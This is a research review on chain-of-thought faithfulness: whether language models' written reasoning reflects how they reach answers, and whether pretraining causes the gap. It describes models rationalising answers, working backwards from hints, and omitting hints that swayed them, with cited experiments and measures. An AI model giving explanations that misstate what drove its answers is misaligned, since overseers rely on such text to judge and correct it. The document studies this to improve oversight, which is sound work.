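# How pretraining makes language models' written reasoning unfaithful

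## Chain of thought, faithfulness and the stages of training

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Many of them write out reasoning before they give a final answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It tends to raise accuracy on hard problems. It also reads like an explanation, so people who supervise these models use it to judge whether to trust an answer. This works only if the text shows what led the model to its answer. Experiments have found many cases where it doesn't, and it is unclear which part of training causes the mismatch.

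Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two paths run in parallel inside the network. One estimates the rough size of the sum while the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the standard school method of carrying the 1, which is not how it computed the answer. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. If so, the mismatch began in pretraining. But Claude had also been through several later stages of training, so the example shows only that such mismatches exist, not which stage causes them.

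Strictly speaking, Claude's account of the carried 1 is a self-explanation, which is a set of reasons that a model gives a reader for its answer, either before or after answering. A chain of thought always comes before the answer, so the model can use it to work out the answer.

### What "faithful" means

Most later work uses the definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation strictly meets this definition. An explanation approximates a much larger computation and loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation does not match the computation. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between models,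 tasks and even individual inputs.

A chain of thought can be faithful and still reach a wrong answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed 1,303 chains of thought from a benchmark labelled by human annotators. In 281 of them, the answer was wrong but the annotators judged the reasoning faithful, meaning that the text showed the mistake. In another 107, the answer was right but the reasoning was unfaithful. Correctness and faithfulness are still somewhat related, since 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer.

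Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, is also separate from faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues print two chains that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote for the same algebra problem. Without help, the model wrongly picks option E. With a hint toward the correct option, B, it writes a locally sound derivation of B and never mentions the hint. A reader could not distinguish this second chain from real work by its text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests altogether because people can tell only whether an explanation convinces them, and if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to the benchmark's own labels, so the counts above are best read as counts of what careful readers consider unfaithful.

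A model is consistent when its outputs fit one another. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent when given a dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the genders were swapped, so that principle alone didn't decide the first case. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 shows why consistency isn't sufficient. The schoolbook method gives the right total for every sum, so Claude's account would stay consistent with its correct answers however many sums one tried, but it would still describe a procedure Claude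 didn't use.

Post-hoc reasoning is text that a model writes after it has in effect settled its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that such text can still be faithful. Someone who knows at once that a whale is a mammal can give the true reasons afterwards. Rationalisation is worse because the text supports the answer with reasons other than those that produced it. Anthropic saw this when Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number and had a hint about the result. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that result. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the same model's internal activity did include the step that its text described.

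### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build modern models in stages, but few publish the details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and their order is a fair guide to current practice.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts its weights, θ, to lower this loss:

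$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that really does come next in the document. Now take a document that holds a question $q$, a worked explanation $e$ of $m$ tokens, and a one-token answer $a$. Leaving out the tokens of the question itself, its share of the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(e_i \mid q, e_{<i}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid q, e)$$

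The sum rewards the model for predicting the author's explanation, and the last term rewards it for predicting the answer from the question and the explanation. The activations affect the loss only through these probabilities, so no term penalises a mismatch between the activations and the explanation. A network that follows $e$ step by step to reach $a$ gets the same loss as one that recognises $a$ from the question and ignores $e$, if both assign the same probabilities to the text.

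Pretraining therefore rewards neither faithfulness nor unfaithfulness in itself. The last term can still favour faithful behaviour by accident, because when $e$ makes $a$ much easier to predict, a network that uses $e$ does better than one that ignores it. This pressure is weaker on easy questions, where the question alone makes the answer nearly certain.

Midtraining continues with the same loss on a smaller, selected body of text. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, and the developers included instruction data and "thinking traces", long samples of reasoning text, to prepare for the later stages. They then trained the model to handle long documents, again by next-token prediction, which produced the base model.

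Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by continuing next-token prediction on example responses. This trains the model to reproduce each response, including its written reasoning, regardless of how the writer actually reached the answer.

Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the assistant to write responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the judge sees the text but not the assistant's activations. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such a judge rewards explanations for being plausible, so this stage adds direct pressure to look convincing.

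Outcome RL, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model write a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$, and then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,a) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(a)]$$

where $R(a)$ is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if not. (Real training runs often add terms, for length or format for instance.) The chain does not appear in $R$. Training therefore strengthens chains that lead to right answers, which gives the model a reason to use its chain and no reason to make the chain complete or legible.

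None of these objectives compares the text with the computation that produced it. Every stage of training lacks a term for faithfulness, so its absence from next-token prediction doesn't show that pretraining in particular is to blame, although people sometimes argue that it does.

### Four ways to measure the gap

The hint test is the best-known test of faithfulness and descends from biased-prompt experiments of 2023. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A model answers a multiple-choice question. The tester then adds a hint toward a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it, and keeps only the cases where the model switches to that option. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the case counts as unfaithful. On three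 small instruction-tuned models, the chain of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of switches for every dataset and type of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava reproduce this result but dispute what it means. They argue that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what influenced the answer. When they replaced the supposedly unfaithful chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so those chains had affected the answer. They also sampled many chains per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, sampling more chains barely raised that chance.

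Their best evidence comes from a swap. Take the question without the hint, $x$, and give the model the chain $c_h$ that it wrote under the hint in place of its ordinary chain $c$. The change in the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer is the part of the hint's influence that travels through the text:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The "natural indirect effect" of the professor's hint was above zero for every small model on every task, even though the hint was never mentioned in the chains of thought.

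The sampling result is weaker than it looks. The chance of at least one mention can only rise with the number of tries. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would reach 0.89 after 16 tries, but someone reading a single chain would still have only a 13% chance of seeing a mention. The automatic judge was also poor, with a reported precision of 36% and recall of 31%, although the results from the other tests held up on chains that contained no hint words. Despite these problems, the swap still shows that a chain can carry a hint's influence to the answer without revealing to the reader that there was a hint. "Post-hoc" is the wrong word for such a chain because it affects the answer, but it still omits the main reason the model switched.

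The hint test also works only when models fall for the hint. Mayne and colleagues note that capable models do so less and less often, leaving the test little to measure.

Intervention tests change the chain of thought but not the question. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short after each sentence, reworded them, added mistakes to them, or replaced them with filler, then checked the final answer. On a 175-billion-parameter model tuned with RLHF, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. If the answer never changes under these tests, that suggests post-hoc reasoning, though post-hoc text can be faithful, as noted above. A change shows only that the answer depends on the chain, which may still omit much of what led to the answer.

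These tests can even give reversed results. Angdembay and colleagues compared one such score, computed by removing steps one at a time, with the human labels. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.349, where 0.5 is guessing. The answers tended to depend more on individual steps in the chains that annotators called unfaithful. The paper's explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can rebuild the answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation tied closely to its answer no longer leads to it. That seems right insofar as the labels are reliable.

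A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activations. The forum post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* uses a typical method for yes-or-no questions, which is to record the activations at the last token before the chain begins, fit a logistic regression on 100 examples to predict whether the final answer will be yes, and test it on 150 others. The AUROC passed 0.9 at some layer on all but one dataset. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, likewise report that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could predict whether a model would rationalise a hinted answer from its activations before the first word of the chain.

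The forum post acknowledges that its questions may have been so easy that the model didn't need a chain of thought, in which case an early answer would not be evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Also, a probe shows only that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, starts from what an explanation is good for. If it is faithful, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Mayne and colleagues have an observer (another language model) make those predictions twice, once from the original question and answer alone and once with the explanation added, and compute

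$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

In an invented example, the observer is right 68% of the time without the explanations and 78% with them. Then NSG = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.10 / 0.32 ≈ 0.31, so the explanations removed about 31% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would score almost the same, 0.30, because the observer had fewer errors to begin with. A negative score means the observer was right less often with the explanations than without them.

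Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patient records that differ in one or two details. Scores varied with the type of question, averaging 42.8% for diabetes records and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which an average score doesn't show. Randomness in a model's answers also limits the highest possible score, to about 78% for one of the two models checked.

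The paper's control experiment raises a more serious worry. In it, the observers read an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. NSG dropped only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. Most of the gain therefore comes from things any competent explainer would say about the case, and only the small remainder is evidence that a model has information about itself to report.

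Verdicts on faithfulness differ across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such methods, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Parcalabescu and Frank go further. They argue that tests that edit a model's input or its chain of thought and observe the output measure only self-consistency, because they never examine the model's inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, this does reveal something true about the model's reasoning, which is that it depends on that input. This seems right, and it supports using the tests to catch explanations that leave out a dependence, but it doesn't show that an explanation that passes is faithful.

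### What an origin in pretraining would mean

Saying that an unfaithful habit originates in pretraining means that the gap between the written reasoning and the model's computation is already present in the base model, that it changes when the pretraining data change, and that later training does not create it.

Most researchers have not tested base models for this gap. Nearly every figure above comes from a model that had already had some tuning as an assistant, so the figures are evidence about whether unfaithfulness exists but provide little evidence about where it comes from. Lanham and colleagues even conjectured, without testing it, that base models would show less post-hoc reasoning, since pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text comes before, including its own chain of thought.

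The condition about data is needed because a gap between the base model's written reasoning and its computation could have another source. A transformer, the standard design for language models, does a lot of computation in parallel that no sequence of sentences would naturally describe, so some mismatch might appear whatever text the model was trained on. Showing that the text matters requires training otherwise similar models on different text and comparing them, which is expensive at full scale.

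Later training could make a model unfaithful in a new way when it was already unfaithful in another. If a base model ignores its chain of thought on easy questions, that does not explain why the tuned version fails to mention a professor's hint. A comparison across stages therefore has to track the same kind of unfaithfulness at each one. Later training may also reduce unfaithfulness, as Mayne and colleagues mention may be the case for Olmo 3.

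Midtraining is usually counted as part of making the base model, but the reasoning text that developers add at this stage often comes from other models, which may themselves have been through preference tuning and outcome RL. A base model can pick up habits from this text that it did not learn from human writing or ordinary web pages. A gap that first appears during midtraining is therefore present before the base model is tuned, but it may still come from another model's reinforcement learning. To tell the effects of midtraining from those of earlier pretraining, one needs a copy of the model from before midtraining. Most developers never release one, but Ettinger and colleagues do.

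## Imitating human explanations

The text that models learn from in pretraining is full of people explaining themselves. Customers say why they returned a kettle, and students show how they got an answer. One common argument traces unfaithful reasoning in language models back to this material:

- People's explanations often leave out or misstate the causes of what they explain.
- Next-token training rewards a model for writing text that resembles those explanations.
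- No term in the training loss compares an explanation with the model's own computation.
- So a model can learn to explain its answers as a person would, whatever it did to reach them.

Turpin and colleagues made a version of this argument in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) to explain biases that their models' reasoning had left out. They also suspected that tuning on human preferences makes the problem worse, so they did not attribute it to pretraining alone.

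A model can reach a low loss by imitating human explanations, but a network that inspected its own activations and reported them in ordinary prose might reach the same loss. Imitation is more likely because it lowers the loss far more often. Knowing what reasons people tend to give helps the model predict every explanation in the corpus. Knowing about its own activations hardly helps with any of them, because they describe the thinking of the people who wrote them, not the model's. Training therefore strongly favors sounding like a person who is explaining something, and barely favors accurate self-report.

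Even if every explanation in the corpus accurately described how its author thought, a model that imitated them would be describing how people reach answers, and it may reach its own answers differently. Unreliable explanations add a pattern of omissions. If people regularly leave out a certain kind of cause, a model that copies them will leave it out too, even when that cause affects its own answer.

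### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

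In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs chosen to influence their later answers. For example, they learned "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled how often students gave the related word (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never offered them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports don't seem to show real insight, since for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected.

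People also claimed influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about their reasons don't look back at the process that produced the choice. They apply a general theory, often supplied by their culture, about what causes that kind of response. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people enjoy parties in general, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. The main evidence is that observers who had only read a description of an experiment predicted influences very similar to the ones participants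 reported, including the mistaken ones.

If that is right, an outsider could have written much of what people write about their reasons, and a language model is an outsider trained on a great deal of that writing. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is something people expect to have that effect. By analogy, a model that has learned people's theories should explain its decisions well when it decides on grounds that people would find sensible, and badly when it decides on grounds that would never occur to them.

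These studies warrant caution. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two researchers were bad at predicting which influences would be real. They admit that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a hidden influence may have been only one cause among several. Critics later reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found evidence that its subjects had some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking study, argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what the shoppers were supposed to be introspecting. For instance, a shopper could be right that the last pair seemed sheerer and wrong only about why.

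A later experiment avoids some of these problems because the experimenters knew that the stated reasons could not have produced the choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when every later claim to have noticed is counted.

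Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. A few people still gave their original reason, such as one who praised a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a radical reading, that people might confabulate their ordinary explanations too. The result doesn't establish this, because people who can invent a reason when tricked may still remember the real one when nobody interferes.

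The effect extends beyond photographs and glances of a few seconds. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters then switched the contents and asked the shoppers to sample their chosen jam or tea again and explain the choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

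These results show that sincere explanations can be wrong. They don't show how many explanations on the web are wrong, because a few hundred people's explanations about stockings and faces aren't a sample of a pretraining corpus. But we can work out what a language model would learn from explanations like these.

Imagine a corpus of transcripts from the stocking table, each giving the position of the four pairs, the shopper's choice and the shopper's reason. Say that shoppers choose the pairs, from left to right, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. A model that ignores position and gives each pair a probability of 25% has an average loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on the choice. A model that learns the effect of position gets this down to

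$$-(0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 1.28$$

so training favours learning it. The stated reasons work differently. No shopper mentions position, so a model that gave a 10% probability to "because it was on the right" would waste that probability and add about −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to its loss on every transcript. The model with the lowest loss therefore chooses by position and talks about the knit. With this corpus, the loss actively penalises an honest account of the choice.

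The example works only because the transcripts record the position of each pair. Most text doesn't record the hidden causes of its authors' choices, and a model can't learn to respond to a cause that is absent from its training data. A model can inherit a human omission in this way only if the cause appears somewhere in the text and affects what people choose, but isn't among the reasons they give.

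### Solutions written after the answer is known

A much more common kind of text omits some of the author's reasoning even though the author isn't mistaken about it. People who write textbook solutions, published proofs and answer keys already know the result. They are showing that the answer is right, not recording how they found it.

A textbook author might factorise x² − 10x + 21 by writing that 3 × 7 = 21 and 3 + 7 = 10, so the expression equals (x − 3)(x − 7). The author may first have tried 1 and 21, whose sum is 22, but the published solution would leave that out. A model learning to predict this solution has seen only the original expression when it reaches the "3". It gets a lower loss if it can already tell that 3 and 7 are the right pair, whether by recognising the problem or by running some sort of search inside the network. Training on such text therefore teaches the model to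 do any search internally and then write only the pair that works.

That statement is true and complete as a justification, but it misleads a user who reads it as a record of how the model reached its answer. The model learned to write justifications from ones people wrote, and readers can't tell from the form of the text that it leaves out the search for the answer.

Ruan and colleagues built a training method on a similar observation in 2025. Their paper, *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treats web text as the compressed result of a longer train of thought that the author didn't write down. They had a language model guess the missing thoughts, and found that a model learned more mathematics from the text with those guesses added than from the text alone. This fits the idea that published text omits much of the thinking behind it, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness, because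 the added thoughts may never have occurred to the authors and the tests measured skill at mathematics.

Polished solutions probably matter more to the imitation argument than mistaken introspection does. They are very common in the material that teaches models to reason, and they leave out work that the model still has to do somewhere.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition example at the start of this report, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 by one method and describes another, is the clearest case of a model giving a human explanation for a non-human process. Anthropic found the method the model actually used by training simpler components, called features, to stand in for parts of the network, then graphing which features strengthened which others between the question and the answer.

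On the graph for 36 + 59, one path deals with the last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's full report on these experiments, describes a feature that responds when the two inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs that end in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. The other path estimates the size of the total. The estimate can be rough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If it narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit settles the answer at 95, with no need to carry.

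Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The network also used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, so Claude's explanation is roughly right about the last digit. It is wrong about the tens digit, where the network made an estimate instead of the exact sum Claude describes.

Claude still had access to traces of the addition while it was writing its explanation, because a transformer can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text when it writes a word. But pretraining gives a model little practice in reporting such traces and a lot of practice in describing how to carry. Mayne and colleagues point to several recent papers in which fine-tuning taught models to report internal information more accurately. This supports the premise that something was missing from ordinary training,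 although it was missing from the later stages as well as from pretraining.

Unlike the shoppers, a child who says "I carried the 1" is usually describing what they did. Claude's imitation of that explanation is unfaithful only because Claude adds differently, so the example supports the imitation argument without relying on the research on human introspection.

The case is less decisive than it looks, though, because Claude may have taken "How did you get that?" as a maths teacher's request for an accepted method, and given a correct demonstration of why the answer is 95. An adult who remembered the answer might do the same. The explanation could also come from tuning, since example responses and human raters presumably favour the school method too. Researchers could test this with Olmo 3 by asking a model the same question before and after tuning.

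Anthropic's method also has limits. The simpler components reproduce the original model's output in only about half of cases, so a graph made from them only partly describes what the network does. But the graph would have to be very wrong for the network to be adding in columns and carrying a digit when the graph shows two parallel paths.

### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could

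Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with the guesses of observers, and Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models. If a model's explanation is only what any well-read writer would say about the case, an explanation from a different model should be just as useful for predicting what the first model will do next.

The control experiment described earlier tests this by giving observers an explanation from another model, always from a different family, that had reached the same answer. No observer belonged to the family of the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the observers' errors that an explanation removes, with all 18 models in the comparison.

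| Model family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 24.8% | 20.8% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 27.8% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 28.6% | 27.8% | 0.8 |

(The GPT-5 figures given earlier come from a version with only the three best models of each family.)

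A model's own explanation was more useful in every family, and the differences are statistically significant, though only just for Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. They note that the advantage holds even when the outside model is stronger. They also argue that it can't come entirely from a model rereading its own chain of thought, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had a small advantage. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off is a better example. Its own explanations scored 31.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations of the same answers scored 22.7%. The 8.9-point difference is the largest in the paper's tests at different levels of reasoning, although the margin of error runs from 4.5 to 13.2.

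One of the paper's examples illustrates the extra information. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet 4.5 cited several factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. In the follow-up question, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted the answer correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

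This rules out the most extreme version of the imitation argument, which holds that an explanation contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. But an outsider's explanation still provides between 84% and 97% of the benefit (the second column of figures divided by the first).

Even the remaining few points don't have to come from introspection. Suppose GPT-5.2 has picked up from its training a strong belief that new employees tend to leave. That belief will affect both its predictions and what it writes when asked about an employee, even one it has made no prediction about. Its explanations would then reveal more about its behaviour than Sonnet 4.5's do, even if no part of the network examined how it made the prediction. People have this kind of advantage too. The partygoer who checks for his enemies knows something that observers don't, but he hasn't observed what caused his enjoyment.

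The high scores of explanations written by other models don't prove that models imitate human explanations either. If all the models diagnose diabetes mainly by glucose levels, each can correctly explain the others' diagnoses, and its explanation of its own diagnosis may also be faithful. The comparison can't distinguish a model that repeats human explanations of diabetes from one that reasons about diabetes as people do and describes that reasoning accurately.

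Misleading explanations are more informative, because they can show whether models make the same mistakes as people. People tend to justify moral choices with respectable principles, and models' explanations of moral choices did poorly. The advantage of a model's own explanation fell to 0.9 points, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations were so misleading that observers did better without them (a score of −30.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an omission typical of people when it predicted someone's income. Its explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but its prediction changed when those details did.

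On average, though, Mayne and colleagues found no sign that models systematically hide their use of race, sex or age. Changing one of these details in the income questions made explanations no more likely than usual to mislead every observer. Changes to more ordinary details did make misleading explanations more likely, by at least 40% for education level and by 83% for whether the patient had received radiation therapy in the breast cancer questions. Copied embarrassment about sensitive topics doesn't explain that pattern. Mayne and colleagues think that models find it hard to put into words how they weigh the considerations most relevant to a task. Any system that had to summarise a complicated judgment in a paragraph would have this problem, whatever text it had learned from.

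### Written working that produces its answer

The imitation argument has so far treated human explanations as written after the fact, but people also write to work something out. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper writes 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds the two to get 1,692. Few people could reach the answer without those lines, so the text is a large part of the process that produced it.

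To work out 47 × 36 by long multiplication, a person writes down 282 (47 × 6) and 1,410 (47 × 30), then adds them. A model trained on this text can learn to use those lines too, because adding the two numbers is much easier than computing 1,692 directly from 47 × 36. Imitating this sort of text can therefore teach a model to depend on what it writes.

So a model that learns from human text should tend to use its chain of thought on problems that people mostly work out on paper, and to write explanations that had little to do with its answer where people mostly decide first and explain later. The contrast that Lanham and colleagues found between algebra and school science questions partly fits this prediction. But the algebra was probably also harder to do without writing anything down, and difficulty alone could explain the result. Their model had also been through RLHF. A better test would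 use a base model and compare problems that are equally hard for it to answer without a chain of thought, some that people solve on paper and some that they solve in their heads.

Text that appears to show how someone reached an answer may have been written after the answer was known. A pupil who has copied 1,692 from the back of the book can fill in steps that lead to it, and the page looks the same as one from a pupil who worked the answer out. Training on either page has the same effect on a model.

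The argument that written reasoning can include real working supports chains of thought better than it supports explanations written after an answer. Claude had already written 95 when the user asked how it got there, so its explanation could not have contributed to the sum. But a chain of thought that contributes to the answer isn't necessarily more informative than a later explanation. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, observers predicted the models' behaviour better from the explanations addressed to users than from the raw chains of thought. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the observers may have missed the important parts of the chains.

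The most direct test of the imitation argument would be to change the explanations in a pretraining corpus, but none of these results comes from doing so. Addition would be a convenient task for this test. Researchers could train two small models on corpora that differ only in how they explain sums, with one describing carrying and the other describing estimating the total and then fixing the last digit. They would then trace how each model adds and ask it how it got its answer.

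If the imitation argument is right, the two models will describe different methods but add in much the same way. If the way they add changes along with the descriptions, then explanations in the training text also shape how a model computes, and imitation could make a model more faithful. In the first case, if the model that learned about estimating adds as Claude does, its explanation will be accurate even though it is imitated. Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people's reports are correct, it is often because the theory they apply happens to fit the case.

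## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Language models, like people, need written steps for only some questions. If a model can get the answer from the question alone, its chain of thought may come too late to affect the answer, even if the text appears to show how the model reached it.

### Why predicting text rewards an early answer

A transformer produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many sequential steps a pass can perform. A single pass is easily enough to recall that whales are mammals, but generally not to answer parity questions, which ask whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models answer these questions at close to chance level without a chain of thought.

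When a model can compute the answer in one forward pass, next-token training rewards it for doing so before the explanation begins, because the answer makes the explanation easier to predict. For example, a model might be asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, where the sentence has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The explanation will probably start with the iPhone, while the explanation for a sentence with no anachronism would start differently. If half the sentences in the corpus contain an anachronism, a model that can't tell which kind of explanation is coming has to split its probability between them, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to its loss at the point where they diverge. A model avoids nearly all of that loss if it has already identified the iPhone as an anachronism, and therefore has the answer before the explanation begins.

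People who write explanations usually know the answer by the time they start, so to predict their first sentence well, a model has to compute the answer before the explanation begins.

Training can also favour computing something early for use much later in the text, since each token can draw on activations from the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues, discussed in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), distinguished "pre-caching", where a model computes something now only because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. The iPhone example is a case of breadcrumbs, so the answer can be there early without any special foresight.

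In ordinary text, an explanation that goes wrong usually ends in the wrong answer, because the same person wrote both. The best prediction is therefore the answer the explanation implies, so pretraining doesn't teach a model to keep an early answer that its explanation contradicts. Lanham and colleagues expected base models to follow their own chains of thought for roughly this reason. Training that rewards right answers gives a model more reason to override a faulty chain. So pretraining may teach a model to compute an answer early, and later training may teach it to stick to that answer.

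### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues set the pattern for testing whether a model settles its answer before writing its reasoning, using the intervention tests described earlier. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from their tuned assistant on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored each benchmark by how often the model gave a different answer with a shortened chain than with the full one, averaged over the places where they cut it. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

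Another model inserted the mistake by rewriting one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the assistant then continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the inserted sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the assistant worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The table gives results for four of the eight tests.

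| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The table also shows that a chain of thought can affect the answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the answer often depended on the chain even though accuracy barely rose, and on HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy. An accuracy gain is therefore a poor sign of whether a model relies on its written reasoning.

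Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with rows of dots. The dots gave the model as many extra forward passes as a real chain would, but accuracy didn't rise. Rewording the chains left accuracy about the same. For that model at least, the benefit of a chain came from its meaning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

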